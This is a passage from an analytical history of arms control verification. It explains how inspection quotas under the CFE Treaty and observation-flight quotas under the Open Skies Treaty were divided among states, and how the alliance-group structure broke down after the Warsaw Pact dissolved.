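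Bach's survey of the allies in 1990 helps explain the appeal of this trade. Portugal had never carried out or received an inspection under the earlier Stockholm agreement on military exercises and had few people who spoke a Slavic language. Its officials thought mixed teams were the best way to use its quota. Norway also favoured mixed teams. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg planned an agreement to train inspectors together and possibly pool their quotas. Iceland, which had no armed forces, took no part in the preparatory meetings.

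A state that traded an inspection for a place on an ally's team still saw an Eastern army at first hand and saved the cost of an aircraft, interpreters and a team leader, but it could not choose the site. According to Harahan and Kuhn, allied guests joined 22 of the 44 inspections that the United States carried out, usually one or two at a time. They came from the Netherlands, France, Germany, Denmark, Spain, Britain and Italy. Four of these countries had large inspection programmes, and Portugal, Luxembourg and Iceland are not on the list, so the places did more than compensate the smallest allies. Larger allies also wanted to see how others ran an inspection.

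The extra inspections added less to American knowledge than one might expect from the argument over them. In Koulik and Kokoski's detection model, if 1 per cent of sites were in violation, increasing the number of random inspections from 20 to 45 would have raised the chance of finding at least one violation from 18 to 36 per cent. Pooling the allies' results would have raised it far more. The allies did share results and built a common database called VERITY. But a government with its own inspections could choose the sites that worried it, which the model leaves out, and did not have to rely on another government's account of what was there.

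### Three-day slots

The VCC's working staff turned the quotas into a calendar that gave each ally three-day blocks and an Eastern country to inspect in each one. The ally chose the site, so the other allies learned only which country a team would visit and when. This suited governments that were unwilling to circulate detailed inspection plans.

The allies needed the calendar mainly because the treaty required most countries to accept no more than two inspection teams at a time. To fit 251 inspections into 120 days, the allies had to start more than two a day. Without a schedule, some teams would have arrived in a country that already had two others and could have turned them away.

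Russia was the country most allies wanted to inspect. The baseline period contained 40 three-day blocks, so with two teams in the country at once, NATO could make at most 80 visits to Russia. A few large allies could easily have used them all. Harahan and Kuhn write that the schedule gave every ally at least some chance to inspect the countries that mattered to it.

Each slot lasted 72 hours, so a team that wanted to inspect two sites had 12 hours less than the 84 the treaty allowed for two inspections in a row. American teams carried out 44 inspections in 33 trips, 22 to a single site and 11 to two sites. Towards the end of the baseline period, the staff sometimes gave an ally two slots in a row, which allowed a team six days in the country.

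Russian teams worked without such a schedule, so they could fit their ten American inspections into two trips. A Russian team that landed in England on 20 July 1992 inspected four sites in seven days, starting with a challenge inspection near Catterick. At the Russian rate of five sites a trip, American teams could have made nine trips instead of 33.

The extra trips were expensive because the United States used military aircraft for every site and challenge inspection in the first year. According to GAO, this cost $3 million more than commercial fares would have. The slots were part of the reason, but American security rules also made airlines impractical by barring inspectors from booking a commercial flight more than 36 hours ahead, in case the booking revealed the inspection. The inspection agency later argued that the risk was small, since the host did not learn which site the team would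 visit until after the team had landed.

Day-to-day coordination depended more on phone calls than on the VCC. When an Eastern state announced an inspection, the host was supposed to tell its allies through diplomatic channels, but these often failed. The United States needed to know where inspectors were heading because it had troops at bases all over Western Europe. It learned of that first Russian visit to England only because the British verification agency faxed it a copy of the notice. Harahan and Kuhn call this informal contact the "backdoor" system. It grew out of the allies' joint practice inspections before the treaty began, and by late 1992 the American, British, French and German agencies were calling each other every day.

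### National verification agencies

The CFE Treaty required every state to inspect others and to escort the inspectors who came to it. Under the Stockholm agreement of 1986, which limited each country to three inspections a year, a few officers at military headquarters could manage both. The CFE Treaty required far more people. The allies with the largest forces set up separate agencies. Most of the others kept a small permanent staff, which trained officers from the regular forces and called them in when it needed a team.

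The table gives Harahan and Kuhn's figures for the early 1990s.

| State | Permanent staff | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 400 | Separate agency; 65 people when it opened in October 1990 |
| France | About 100 | Separate agency |
| United Kingdom | 120, later just under 100 | Separate agency |
| Belgium | 20–30 | Small staff that borrowed people from the forces |
| Netherlands | 16–18 | Small staff, with 110–120 trained inspectors and escorts in the army and air force |
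| Russia | 150–200 | Existing Soviet agency, which also handled other treaties |
| Poland | 85 authorised | Separate civilian-run agency |
| Belarus | 87 authorised, under 50 in place in July 1992 | New agency with former Soviet staff |
| Ukraine | About 50 | New agency, with four support centres of 25–45 people each |

The French and British units were smaller than planned. Germany's was slightly larger, partly because it absorbed 140 people from East Germany's verification unit after unification. The United States expanded its On-Site Inspection Agency, which it had founded for the INF Treaty with about 200 full-time staff.

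Italy went furthest in using borrowed inspectors. It gave about 250 people a course on the treaty, sent them back to their regular units and recalled them for a few days' refresher training before a mission. One team was always on duty in case an Eastern state announced a visit.

Trained staff were a constraint as well as money. Most allies wanted inspectors who spoke Russian, and the Dutch head of arms control estimated that an officer needed about a year and a half to learn enough. The German team leaders spent nine months at a language school before their agency opened. Some of the new Eastern states had trouble finding anyone with experience, because most Soviet arms control experts stayed in Russia when the Soviet Union broke up. Five of the eight successor states in the treaty had little or no experience of inspections. Belarus was better off, because American teams had inspected there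 more than 100 times under the INF Treaty and the local escorts stayed on.

GAO provides the fullest account of costs, although only for the United States. It estimated that American agencies would spend $134.4 million on the treaty in fiscal years 1992 to 1994, excluding the Central Intelligence Agency, which did not supply figures. The inspection agency accounted for $54.4 million of the total. Inspection and escort missions by all agencies cost $33.2 million, less than the $38.2 million spent on managing the programme. Destroying weapons and transferring them to allies cost another $26.4 million.

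The agencies had reported only about $96 million. GAO found that most of the rest was salaries they had left out, for the equivalent of about 160 full-time jobs. Other governments with inspectors on their regular military payroll would have had the same difficulty working out what the treaty cost them, so comparisons with the budget of a central inspectorate need some care.

American policy was to use every right the treaty gave, and GAO questioned whether this was still worth the money once relations with the East had improved. Visits to watch weapons being destroyed had no quota, so the United States did not need the VCC's permission to do more of them. It also sent people on most of the inspections that other allies led. In the first year American inspectors saw 94 per cent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact states destroyed. GAO estimated that joining other allies' inspections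 cost more than $2 million, and that sending a quarter fewer people on them would have saved about $500,000.

### What the inspectors found

The United States used 44 of its 45 baseline inspections and called off the last because of unrest in Georgia. Its teams went to nine countries, most often Russia. The Eastern states used only half of their quota. Russia carried out 105 of their 188 inspections, and no other former Soviet republic carried out any. Eastern teams visited 23 American sites, although the United States had to accept up to 33 inspections. Many Eastern governments were short of money, and several were at war. Nobody else could make up the shortfall, because the group quota reserved the remaining inspections for the Eastern states and the Western states had agreed not to inspect each other.

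Only one of the 44 American inspections was a challenge inspection. On 11 August 1992 a team flew to Minsk, in Belarus, to look at a large store of tanks missing from the 1990 declarations. An hour after landing, the team leader asked to inspect an area at Urechye. Belarusian officials agreed within two hours and let the team into the store. They explained that the tanks belonged to a reserve base that Belarus was going to declare within days. The installation also held two declared units, and the escorts kept the team away from them because visiting them would have counted as separate inspections.

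This case is the closest the baseline inspections came to finding hidden weapons, but it is ambiguous. The inspectors confirmed that a large undeclared store existed. But Belarus had become independent only eight months earlier, and the Soviet Union had made the original declaration, so the late entry may have been honest. The Americans also knew about the tanks before they left, so the inspection confirmed information they already had, as Koulik and Kokoski expected challenge inspections to do.

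Russian inspectors formally recorded four disagreements at American sites, all in September 1992. They argued that three mine-clearing vehicles at Kaiserslautern were really tanks. Twice they said that ambulances built on the M-113 armoured personnel carrier should count as armoured combat vehicles, because crews could quickly strip out the medical fittings. The fourth disagreement was over whether two fenced military facilities on either side of a civilian road formed one site or two. Nobody had hidden anything, and the two sides differed only over the treaty's definitions.

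By November 1995 the parties had carried out more than 2,500 inspections, and disputes had arisen in fewer than 50 of them (under 2 per cent), according to Harahan and Kuhn. Watson (2020) cites a later total of more than 5,000 inspections. These numbers are good evidence that the system ran smoothly. Around thirty states, some of them enemies a few years before, regularly let foreign officers count their weapons, and inspectors and escorts settled most disagreements on the spot.

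The inspection figures are much weaker evidence about cheating. Calculating how often inspectors caught violations requires knowing how many there were, and a low number of disputes could mean that states were honest or that inspectors missed things. The total of 2,500 also includes visits to watch weapons being destroyed, which made up 264 of NATO's 595 inspections in the first year. The host chose the place and announced the date of these visits, so they could not reveal a hidden tank.

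The count of disputes also leaves out problems that GAO found by late 1993. One state claimed to have destroyed 60 tanks by the agreed methods but properly showed inspectors the remains of only 39. In another case, inspectors could not tell whether parts came from 43 destroyed tanks or were spares. One state twice gave notice too late, and NATO could not confirm what had happened to 20 tanks and 42 artillery pieces. American officials had still not decided whether to accept hundreds of such claims. A single inspection could cover dozens of weapons, and a team that arrived too late had nothing to dispute, so there could be many doubtful weapons even when there were few disputes.

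Adding up the announced cuts revealed the largest known shortfall. When the Soviet Union broke up, its successors promised to cut at least as many weapons as it had agreed to cut. By November 1993 the cuts they had announced fell 3,469 weapons short of that total, including 1,072 tanks. Russia said it had passed some of the equipment to Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia, which disputed the amounts. Two years later these three states, along with Russia, Ukraine and Belarus, missed the final deadline for their reductions, although the parties as a whole had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons, more than the treaty required.

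## What happened to the groups after the Warsaw Pact dissolved

The CFE Treaty's quota rules assumed that each side could act as a group. When inspections began in July 1992, only NATO could do so. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved a year earlier and the Soviet Union had broken up in December 1991, but the treaty still treated the former members and their successors as one Eastern group, with a shared limit on weapons and a shared right to inspect the West. *When the Past Meets the Future* (Zellner and Dunay, 1998) describes the group as existing only as a "fictitious unity".

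The negotiators had partly expected the Warsaw Pact to dissolve. Zellner and Dunay say this is why the treaty refers to "groups of States Parties" and not to alliances. The wording let the group outlive the alliance without any change to the text, and the group formally lasted for more than thirty years.

### The Tashkent agreement

The treaty gave the Soviet Union one set of weapons limits and one passive quota, which eight successor states then had to divide. They did so in Tashkent on 15 May 1992, two months before inspections began, in the *Agreement on the Principles and Procedures for the Implementation of the Treaty* (1992).

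Each of the eight Soviet successor states in the treaty took on its rights and duties. Russia took responsibility for the former Soviet troops still in Germany, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania until they withdrew. Ukraine and Belarus each became responsible for the units that returned to it. The three Baltic states did not join the treaty, and the Joint Consultative Group settled their departure without renegotiating the text.

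The agreement then divided the weapons. The eight limits together could not exceed the old Soviet ones.

| State | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery | Combat aircraft | Attack helicopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 6,400 | 11,480 | 6,415 | 3,450 | 890 |
| Ukraine | 4,080 | 5,050 | 4,040 | 1,090 | 330 |
| Belarus | 1,800 | 2,600 | 1,615 | 260 | 80 |
| Armenia | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
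| Azerbaijan | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Georgia | 220 | 220 | 285 | 100 | 50 |
| Moldova | 210 | 210 | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| Kazakhstan | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **13,150** | **20,000** | **13,175** | **5,150** | **1,500** |

Kazakhstan's limits of zero apply only to the small part of the country west of the Ural River, the only part the treaty covers. A state that wanted to raise a limit needed the agreement of every other signatory with an interest in the matter, and a cut by one state did not entitle another to an increase.

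Inspections received much less attention. The eight states promised that in the first 120 days their combined passive quota would be at least as large as the Soviet Union's would have been, based on the data it supplied when it signed the treaty. On the February 1991 figures, that meant 182 inspections. Without this promise, the break-up could have reduced the number of inspections NATO was entitled to. But the promise was collective, and the agreement did not specify which state would host more inspections if another declared fewer objects than expected.

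It is unclear whether the successor states kept to the arrangement. NATO had fewer inspections to share out in 1992 than the 1991 lists implied, but part of the reason may be that the Central European states declared fewer objects.

### How the Eastern group shared out its inspections

Far less is known about how the Eastern states divided their inspections than about NATO's bargaining. The *Protocol on Inspection* required every state to announce its active quota for the baseline period by 19 March 1991, 120 days after signature. The Soviet Union, which took half of the group's inspections, therefore made its claim before it dissolved. Sixteen months later, its successors had to decide who would use those inspections. The Tashkent agreement contains no formula for this. Its signatories only agreed to cooperate on inspections and to form multinational teams for visits to countries outside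 the eight.

Russia was the only Soviet successor state to carry out inspections in the baseline period, so Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Romania and Bulgaria must have carried out the 83 Eastern inspections that were not Russia's. *The Implementation of Conventional Arms Control Agreements* (Wallner 1997) gives a total of 2,351 inspections up to November 1995, slightly below the 2,500 in the official US history. NATO states carried out 1,557 of them, which leaves about 794 for the Eastern group. Armenia, Belarus and Ukraine had begun to inspect by then, but Azerbaijan, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Moldova had not.

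On average, the Eastern states hosted more than twice as many inspections as they carried out. Wallner attributes this largely to a lack of coordination. A state that planned its inspections alone paid more and learned less than the NATO states, which prepared theirs together and pooled the results. The treaty gave both groups the same freedom to organise themselves, but only NATO had a staff and a committee to do it.

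The unused half of the Eastern baseline quota may also explain why there is little evidence that the Eastern states quarreled over inspections. NATO members had competed for scarce inspections, whereas an Eastern state that wanted one could probably have it. Zellner and Dunay mention "lively battles" inside the Eastern group over how to allocate treaty obligations, but these were more likely about weapons limits, which every state cared about, than about inspections, which many could not afford.

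### Inspections within the Eastern group

Each state could inspect another member of its group up to five times a year, so the other thirteen Eastern states could together inspect Russia up to 65 times a year. Each inspection used up part of Russia's passive quota.

If Russia had 49 per cent of the 910 Soviet objects, the same as its share of the Soviet tank limit, it had about 443. Its passive quota would then have been 44 inspections a year during the reductions and 66 a year afterwards. So the other Eastern states could, on paper, have left NATO with no inspections in Russia during the reduction years and one a year after that.

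This needed the cooperation of all thirteen, and by 1992 many of them wanted to know what Russia was doing as much as NATO did. Wallner notes that Russian troops were in Moldova without the consent the treaty required. Ukraine and Russia had also not agreed on how to divide the Black Sea Fleet. The cap of five hindered these states more than it endangered them. Luxembourg, in the other group, could in principle have inspected Russia more often than Moldova could, though Moldova had no money for inspections and never reached the cap.

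Eastern states did use their right to inspect one another, though the number of these inspections is uncertain. Wallner records that NATO inspectors had joined 20 of them as guests by November 1995. His other figures give a rough minimum of 32. If Eastern states hosted more than twice the 794 inspections they carried out, they hosted at least 1,589, which is 32 more than NATO's 1,557. The true number may be much higher. Few of these inspections probably took place in the four-month baseline period, however. NATO (1993) put the total for that period at about 450, and the 251 inspections allotted to the allies and the 188 by Eastern states account for nearly all of it.

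Each of these visits left fewer inspections for the West. But Wallner does not list the practice among the treaty's problems, and NATO governments probably did not object to it, since they sent their own inspectors along. They had feared that Russia's allies would shield it from inspection. That concern did not apply when Poland or Ukraine inspected Russia, and NATO also learned something if the inspecting state shared its report.

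### Guest inspectors and shared data

NATO responded to the imbalance in January 1993, when the allies collectively invited the Eastern states to send guest inspectors on NATO teams, according to the official US history's chapter on the treaty's first years, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts. Guests soon joined teams on visits to Eastern Europe and the successor states. By mid-November NATO had counted more than 60 joint inspections, some at sites where the host was destroying weapons.

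The arrangement avoided the cap on inspections within a group, because the treaty counts an inspection against the state that leads it and lets a team include nationals of any other party. When a Polish officer went to Russia with a British team, the inspection counted as British, so Poland still had its own five inspections. As on the allies' mixed teams in 1992, the guest inspector's government saved money but did not choose the site.

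NATO also opened its courses for inspectors to the Eastern states in 1993, and the VCC, the committee that had allocated inspections among the allies, held seminars for the heads of all the verification agencies. All fourteen Eastern states except Kazakhstan were due to attend the one in Brussels in November 1993. In 1994 the allies offered access to VERITY, NATO's database of the parties' annual declarations, notifications and inspection reports. Every Eastern state except Moldova accepted, so even governments that had never carried out an inspection could read what other countries' teams had found.

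By November 1995, 165 Eastern guests had taken part in NATO inspections. If each joined one, they were present at no more than 11 per cent of the 1,557 inspections. Guests from other allies took part in 1,247, or 80 per cent. The Eastern states saw a modest sample of inspections first-hand and depended on the database for the rest. They also depended on NATO's goodwill, since the treaty did not oblige any state to take guests or share a report.

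These measures made the groups less important in everyday work. An Armenian or Romanian official could see much the same information as a Danish one. However, the legal rules had not changed, and the weapons limits still depended on a state's group.

### NATO takes in members of the Eastern group

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in March 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004. All six remained in the Eastern group under the 1990 treaty. Dunay and Zellner, in *The Adaptation of the CFE Treaty*, judge that the groups had become "meaningless" by 1999.

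The dissolution disrupted the weapons limits most. Poland's tanks still counted towards the Eastern ceiling after it joined NATO, so NATO as a whole could have more tanks than the treaty allowed the Western group. Russia argued that enlarging NATO without first revising the treaty would violate it. NATO saw no legal connection between enlargement and revision.

The inspection rules also produced odd results. Poland declared 134 objects in 1991, and at the long-term rate of 15 per cent it would have had to accept 20 inspections a year. Germany, its new ally, could have carried out ten of them, the most the treaty allowed any one state. Russia could have carried out only five, because it was in Poland's group. By 2004, 96 of the 224 pairs with one state from each group consisted of two NATO allies. Within Poland's group, 48 pairs consisted of a new NATO member and a former Soviet state, and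 these fell under the cap of five.

According to the US Senate's report, *Inspections and Verification*, the CFE treaty required an extraordinary conference if a party announced that it was leaving one group for the other. But moving Poland to the Western group would have meant fitting its weapons under a ceiling that the sixteen older allies had already divided among themselves, and Russia opposed any increase in NATO's limits. Zellner and Dunay describe three options for dealing with this problem.

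- **Keep both groups for the purposes of the treaty only.** This required no amendment. A negotiator in Vienna described the idea of NATO members sitting in the opposing group as "political science fiction", and NATO itself proposed a review of the group structure in October 1996.
- **Redefine a group as states with a joint military command.** Russia proposed this in April 1996. Only NATO had such a command, so NATO would have had a collective limit while Russia and the others had only national ones. Each new member would have forced the allies to divide their weapons limits again, and Zellner and Dunay thought that a second round of enlargement would then have been unlikely.
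- **Abolish the groups and give every state its own limits.** NATO proposed this in February 1997. It suited an alliance that could go on coordinating its members whatever the treaty called them, and for the same reason Russia was bound to see it as favouring NATO.

The parties chose to abolish the groups and agreed on the outline of a new system in July 1997. Each state would have a national ceiling for its own weapons, wherever they were, and a territorial ceiling for all the ground weapons in its country, including those of foreign forces. Russia dropped its demand for a collective limit on NATO, and in return the allies announced cuts of about 11,000 weapons in their ceilings.

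The rest took until 1999, mainly because the NATO allies disagreed. The United States wanted freedom to send forces temporarily into a country above its territorial ceiling, and Germany feared that this would defeat the purpose of the ceilings. In 1998 a Russian admiral calculated that NATO could add up to 1,799 tanks in Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic by using every exception it had proposed. Russia accepted the exceptions in March 1999, after those three states and Slovakia agreed to lower their ceilings by a total of 1,700 weapons. By then the three had already joined NATO.

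This argument did not involve inspections, and the mandate that the parties agreed at Lisbon in December 1996 left the verification rules as they were. Ending the groups would still require some changes to those rules, because the 1990 protocol made each group responsible for dividing up its inspections.

### The quota rules in the Adaptation Agreement

The 30 parties signed the OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) in Istanbul on 19 November 1999. The OSCE, or Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is the later name of the CSCE. The agreement deleted the definition of a group of States Parties and replaced the whole inspection protocol. The table compares its quota rules with the permanent 1990 rules, which applied after the weapons had been destroyed.

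| Rule | 1990 protocol | 1999 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly passive quota | 15% of objects, with no rule on rounding | 20% of objects, rounded to the nearest whole number |
| Challenge inspections | Up to 23% of the declared site inspections due on the state's territory | The same, rounded to the nearest whole number |
| Minimum each year | One declared site inspection and one challenge inspection | The same |
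| Who divides the inspections | Each group | Nobody; each state announces its own active quota by 15 January |
| Inspections of a state's own side | Up to five a year in any one state | No separate limit |
| Most that one state may use | 50% of the host's passive quota | The same |
| Teams in a country at once | Two, or 2% of the inspections due, whichever is greater | Two |
| Costs after arrival | Mostly paid by the host | Host pays for 75% of the quota, inspecting states for 25% |

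Twenty per cent of Poland's 134 objects, for example, is 26.8, so Poland would have had to accept 27 inspections a year, seven more than before. If there were no foreign objects on its soil, up to six of these could have been challenge inspections. Poland would have paid for 20 and the inspecting states for seven, under arrangements that the Joint Consultative Group still had to work out. No single state could have insisted on more than 13.

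Russia and Ukraine had extra obligations because of the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the treaty area, where the 1990 treaty set tighter limits. Russia had to accept up to ten supplementary inspections a year and Ukraine one, all at the inspecting states' expense. Four of Russia's ten were for areas that a 1996 amendment had taken out of the flank zone, such as the Pskov, Volgograd and Astrakhan regions, and six were for the rest of the Leningrad and North Caucasus military districts. The other states could not make more supplementary inspections than ordinary quota inspections in these areas in a year, so they had to use part of the normal quota there too.

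The agreement did not replace the groups with another way of dividing scarce inspections. If the active quotas that states announced for Russia added up to more than Russia's passive quota, no rule determined which states could inspect. A host had to tell all parties how much of its quota was left whenever it received a request, and again within 72 hours of a team's departure. The likely result was first come, first served. The agreement allowed states to coordinate "as they deem appropriate", which favoured NATO because it already had a committee and a calendar for this.

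Abolishing the groups also removed the cap of five inspections, which had slowed attempts to fill a state's quota with friendly visits. Only the 50 per cent rule remained, so two friendly states could have used up a host's entire quota. Under the 1990 rules, filling Poland's quota of 20 inspections a year would have taken four friendly states in its own group. The Lisbon mandate's instruction to leave verification alone may be one reason the negotiators did not replace the cap with a stronger safeguard.

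One new type of inspection was closer to a joint effort. If an exercise or a temporary deployment pushed the weapons in a country above its territorial ceiling, the country could not refuse inspections of the whole area involved. For a deployment of up to 153 tanks, 241 armoured vehicles and 140 artillery pieces over the ceiling (roughly a brigade), the first inspection could come on day 30, the second on day 90, the third on day 180, and another every 90 days after that. For a larger deployment, the first two could come on days 27 and 75.

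These teams could have 20 members, or five from the leading state and one from each other participating state, whichever was greater. They could spend up to 72 hours in the area. The interested states were to meet in the Joint Consultative Group and choose a leader from among themselves. The host and any state with forces in the area could not join. All 30 parties would thus have had a way to form a single team when tension was highest, without a permanent inspectorate.

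None of these rules took effect. The agreement needed ratification by all 30 parties, and only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved it. Russia had also committed at Istanbul to withdraw forces from Georgia and Moldova. According to RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, both NATO and the OSCE later expressed concern that it had not done so. The NATO states refused to ratify the agreement until it did. Russia considered the withdrawals a separate matter and the refusal an excuse. The 1990 treaty therefore stayed in force with its two groups, and after 2004 six of the fourteen members of the Eastern group belonged to NATO.

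### Suspension and withdrawal

Russia announced on 14 July 2007 that it would suspend the treaty after 150 days, a date recorded in NTI's copy of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990). The treaty lets a state withdraw at 150 days' notice if its supreme interests are in danger, but has no clause on suspension. Russia's reasons included the NATO states' failure to ratify the 1999 agreement and American military plans in Eastern Europe. Russia stopped sending data and accepting inspections in December 2007.

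For four years the NATO states kept meeting their obligations to Russia, hoping it would return. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop, and the other NATO members in the treaty, along with Georgia and Moldova, did the same. They no longer gave Russia data or let its inspectors in, but they continued to apply the treaty to everyone else. In March 2015 Russia also stopped attending the Joint Consultative Group.

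The other 29 parties continued to exchange data and inspect one another. Figures for these years are hard to find, but the 1991 declarations give a rough idea of how little the inspections could now achieve. The five Central European states had 597 of the Eastern group's 1,507 objects. If Russia had about 443, the remaining successor states had about 467. Without Russia, about 56 per cent of the objects the Western group could inspect were in countries that had joined NATO, and the rest were mainly in Ukraine and Belarus. Ukraine, Georgia and Moldova could still inspect their neighbours' barracks, but not those of Russia, which had troops on their territory.

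Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended any prospect of reviving the CFE treaty. Russia began formal withdrawal in May 2023 and left on 7 November. Most of the treaty's NATO members suspended their participation by the end of the year, and Turkey followed in 2024.

In late 2026 the CFE treaty still exists, but inspections under it no longer take place between NATO and Russia or among NATO members. The allies suspended the treaty rather than withdrawing, so they could resume it without signing anything new. Russia's return would be harder because the 1990 treaty has no procedure for admitting new members. The unratified 1999 agreement would have created one.

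### The quotas and the politics

Russia's main complaints were about the flank limits, NATO's enlargement and the failure to ratify the 1999 agreement, not the number of inspections. Moscow could accept the overall weapons limits, which were higher than the forces it needed or had, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe Is Denounced*. The flank limits annoyed the Russian military because they restricted its forces in the Caucasus. The instruction at Lisbon to leave verification alone also suggests that the parties were broadly satisfied with how inspections worked.

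The flank dispute shows where the inspections stopped being useful. Russia was in open breach of the flank limits when they took effect in November 1995. According to Wallner, it had also understated its holdings there by almost half, leaving out marines, coastal forces, a parachute regiment and other units. The other states knew this but agreed to call the violation "technical". In May 1996 they redrew the zone so that Russia could keep 8,716 ground weapons in the old flank area, falling to 7,900 in 1999. The treaty had allowed 4,360. More inspections would not have changed that outcome, because governments already knew about the violation and were not willing to enforce the original limits.

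Inspectors also could not safely enter the parts of the Caucasus where fighting was going on, and a larger quota would not have helped. Dunay argues in *Either Bring the Adapted CFE Treaty into Force or Do Not* that the treaty's rules were designed for peacetime and could not cope with violent conflict.

Politics was therefore the main cause of the collapse, but the group structure made it harder to avoid. The passive quota depended on a count of each state's own objects, so when eight successor states took the Soviet Union's place, each could make its own list. The 1999 agreement kept this method with a higher percentage. But the rules on active quotas and on inspections within a group depended on alliance membership, as the weapons ceilings did, and they stopped making sense when the alliances changed.

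The CFE treaty still treated Poland as Russia's partner, and changing that required a new agreement that all 30 states had to ratify, so any one of them could block it. NATO used this veto to press Russia to withdraw its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and Russia then cited the deadlock as a reason to suspend its participation. A treaty without groups would still have faced a dispute over NATO's growth, because Russia objected to the alliance's total strength, but it would not have needed unanimous ratification just to reclassify Poland.

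## How Open Skies divided observation flights

The Open Skies Treaty avoided the problem that Poland had under the CFE Treaty, because it never assigned its members to sides. When NATO prepared its negotiating position in 1989, the allies discussed whether flights should go only from one alliance to the other. France and a growing number of other West European states opposed this, according to Dunay's *The Treaty on Open Skies in Force*. Under that rule, members of the same alliance could not have observed each other, and some of the Soviet Union's allies were probably keener to fly over the Soviet Union than over Western Europe. By the time the parties signed in March 1992, the Warsaw Pact no longer existed. Each party therefore has the right to fly over every other party, and a group exists only where states choose to form one.

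### Passive quotas and the limits on active quotas

Annex A of the *Treaty on Open Skies* lists each state's passive quota, the number of flights it must accept each year. The United States has 42, Russia and Belarus share 42, and no other state has more than 12. The treaty gives no formula for these numbers, but OSCE's *Open Skies*, an article on the treaty's first twenty years, names area, population, and military, strategic and economic importance as the factors behind them.

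A country's quota depends only partly on its area. Canada has the same quota as Britain, which is about a fortieth of its size. Norway has a quota of seven flights, while Spain, which is larger, has four, probably because Norway borders Russia. Britain must accept one flight for every 20,000 square kilometres of territory, while Russia and Belarus must accept one for every 410,000.

Longer flights make up for some of this difference. Annex A sets a maximum flight distance for each airfield: 6,500 kilometres from Vorkuta or Magadan in Russia, 1,500 kilometres for a British flight that takes in the Scilly or Shetland Islands, and 600 kilometres from Prague. If every flight went the longest permitted distance, 42 flights over Russia and Belarus would cover 273,000 kilometres and 12 over Britain would cover 18,000. Per square kilometre, Britain would then get nearly five times the flight distance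 that Russia and Belarus get, compared with twenty times the number of flights.

A state's active quota, the number of flights it may carry out, cannot exceed its passive quota, the number it must accept. Portugal accepts two flights a year, so it can fly no more than two. Rights are also reciprocal, so if Turkey may fly over Ukraine twice, Ukraine may do the same over Turkey, although neither has to claim or use its flights.

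The treaty also limits how many of a host's flights one state can take to half of the observing state's "total active quota" or half of the host's passive quota, whichever is less, rounded up. Dunay explains that negotiators expected too many states to ask for flights over the same country.

This limit is awkwardly worded, but the parties apparently set it at half of the most flights a state could ever hold. On that reading, the limit over Russia and Belarus was 21 for the United States, four for Norway and one for Portugal. If "total active quota" had meant the flights a state actually received that year, the American limit would have been five in the first distribution, when the United States had eight of its nine flights over Russia and Belarus. The Open Skies Consultative Commission's *Distribution of active quotas for observation flights in the year 2005* cites the rule and also gives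 the United States eight of nine flights over the two countries.

### The first distribution

The negotiators divided the first active quotas themselves and wrote them into Annex A. For a gradual start, they required each host to accept only 75 per cent of its passive quota, rounded down. This limit was 31 flights for the United States (0.75 × 42 = 31.5) and the same for Russia and Belarus. The table compares the limit with the flights allotted to other states over each host, counting a shared flight once.

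| Host | Passive quota | Ceiling at 75% | Flights others received |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42 | 31 | 4 |
| Canada | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| France | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Germany | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Italy | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Turkey | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| United Kingdom | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Norway | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Benelux | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Denmark | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Greece | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iceland | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Spain | 4 | 3 | 0 |
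| Portugal | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| **NATO members** | **147** | **108** | **34** |
| Russia and Belarus | 42 | 31 | 28 |
| Ukraine | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Poland | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Romania | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bulgaria | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Czechoslovakia | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Hungary | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| **Former Warsaw Pact** | **78** | **57** | **55** |

Almost all the competition was for flights over the East. States claimed 55 of the 57 flights available there but only 34 of the 108 over NATO members. Poland ended up with one more flight than its ceiling, and the treaty contains no explanation for this.

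Of the 28 flights over Russia and Belarus, the United States received eight, and Britain, France and Germany received three each. Canada, Italy, Norway and Turkey had two each, and Benelux, Denmark and Poland had one each. In return, Russia and Belarus could make 26 flights over NATO members, only four of them over the United States.

No NATO member asked for a flight over another, but 12 of the 55 flights over former Warsaw Pact states went to their former allies. Hungary and Romania each received a flight over the other, and Ukraine received one over each of its four western neighbours in the treaty.

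### What a group gains and gives up

The Treaty on Open Skies allows two kinds of group. Two or more states can form a group by giving the other parties six months' notice, and a member can leave on the same terms.

- **Separate passive quotas.** Each member still accepts its own number of flights, but the members can redistribute their active quotas among themselves during the year. In return, an outside state may concentrate its flights on one of them. If it holds two flights over one member and one over another, it may fly three times over the first and skip the second.
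- **A common quota.** The group has one passive and one active quota, and its members fly on behalf of the group. Outside states may use their flights over any member or cross several in one mission.

Only two groups have formed, Russia with Belarus and the three Benelux countries, and each has a common quota. A separate article of the treaty also treats Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg as a single party for most purposes. They share a quota of six flights a year, one airfield for visiting aircraft and one seat in the distribution of quotas. Luxembourg would gain little from a quota of its own, but it cannot fly without the others, and observers from several countries could together use all six flights over the Netherlands.

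Belarus shares with Russia a quota as large as the American one, although by 2020 it had no certified aircraft or sensors. The arrangement also suits Russia, because each flight that an outside state makes over Belarus leaves one fewer to make over Russia. But the two states cannot stop observers from making all 42 flights over Russia.

NATO never formed a group under the treaty and had little reason to. Its members could coordinate their requests without one, and a formal group with separate quotas would have let Russia concentrate more flights on whichever ally interested it most.

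### The yearly distribution

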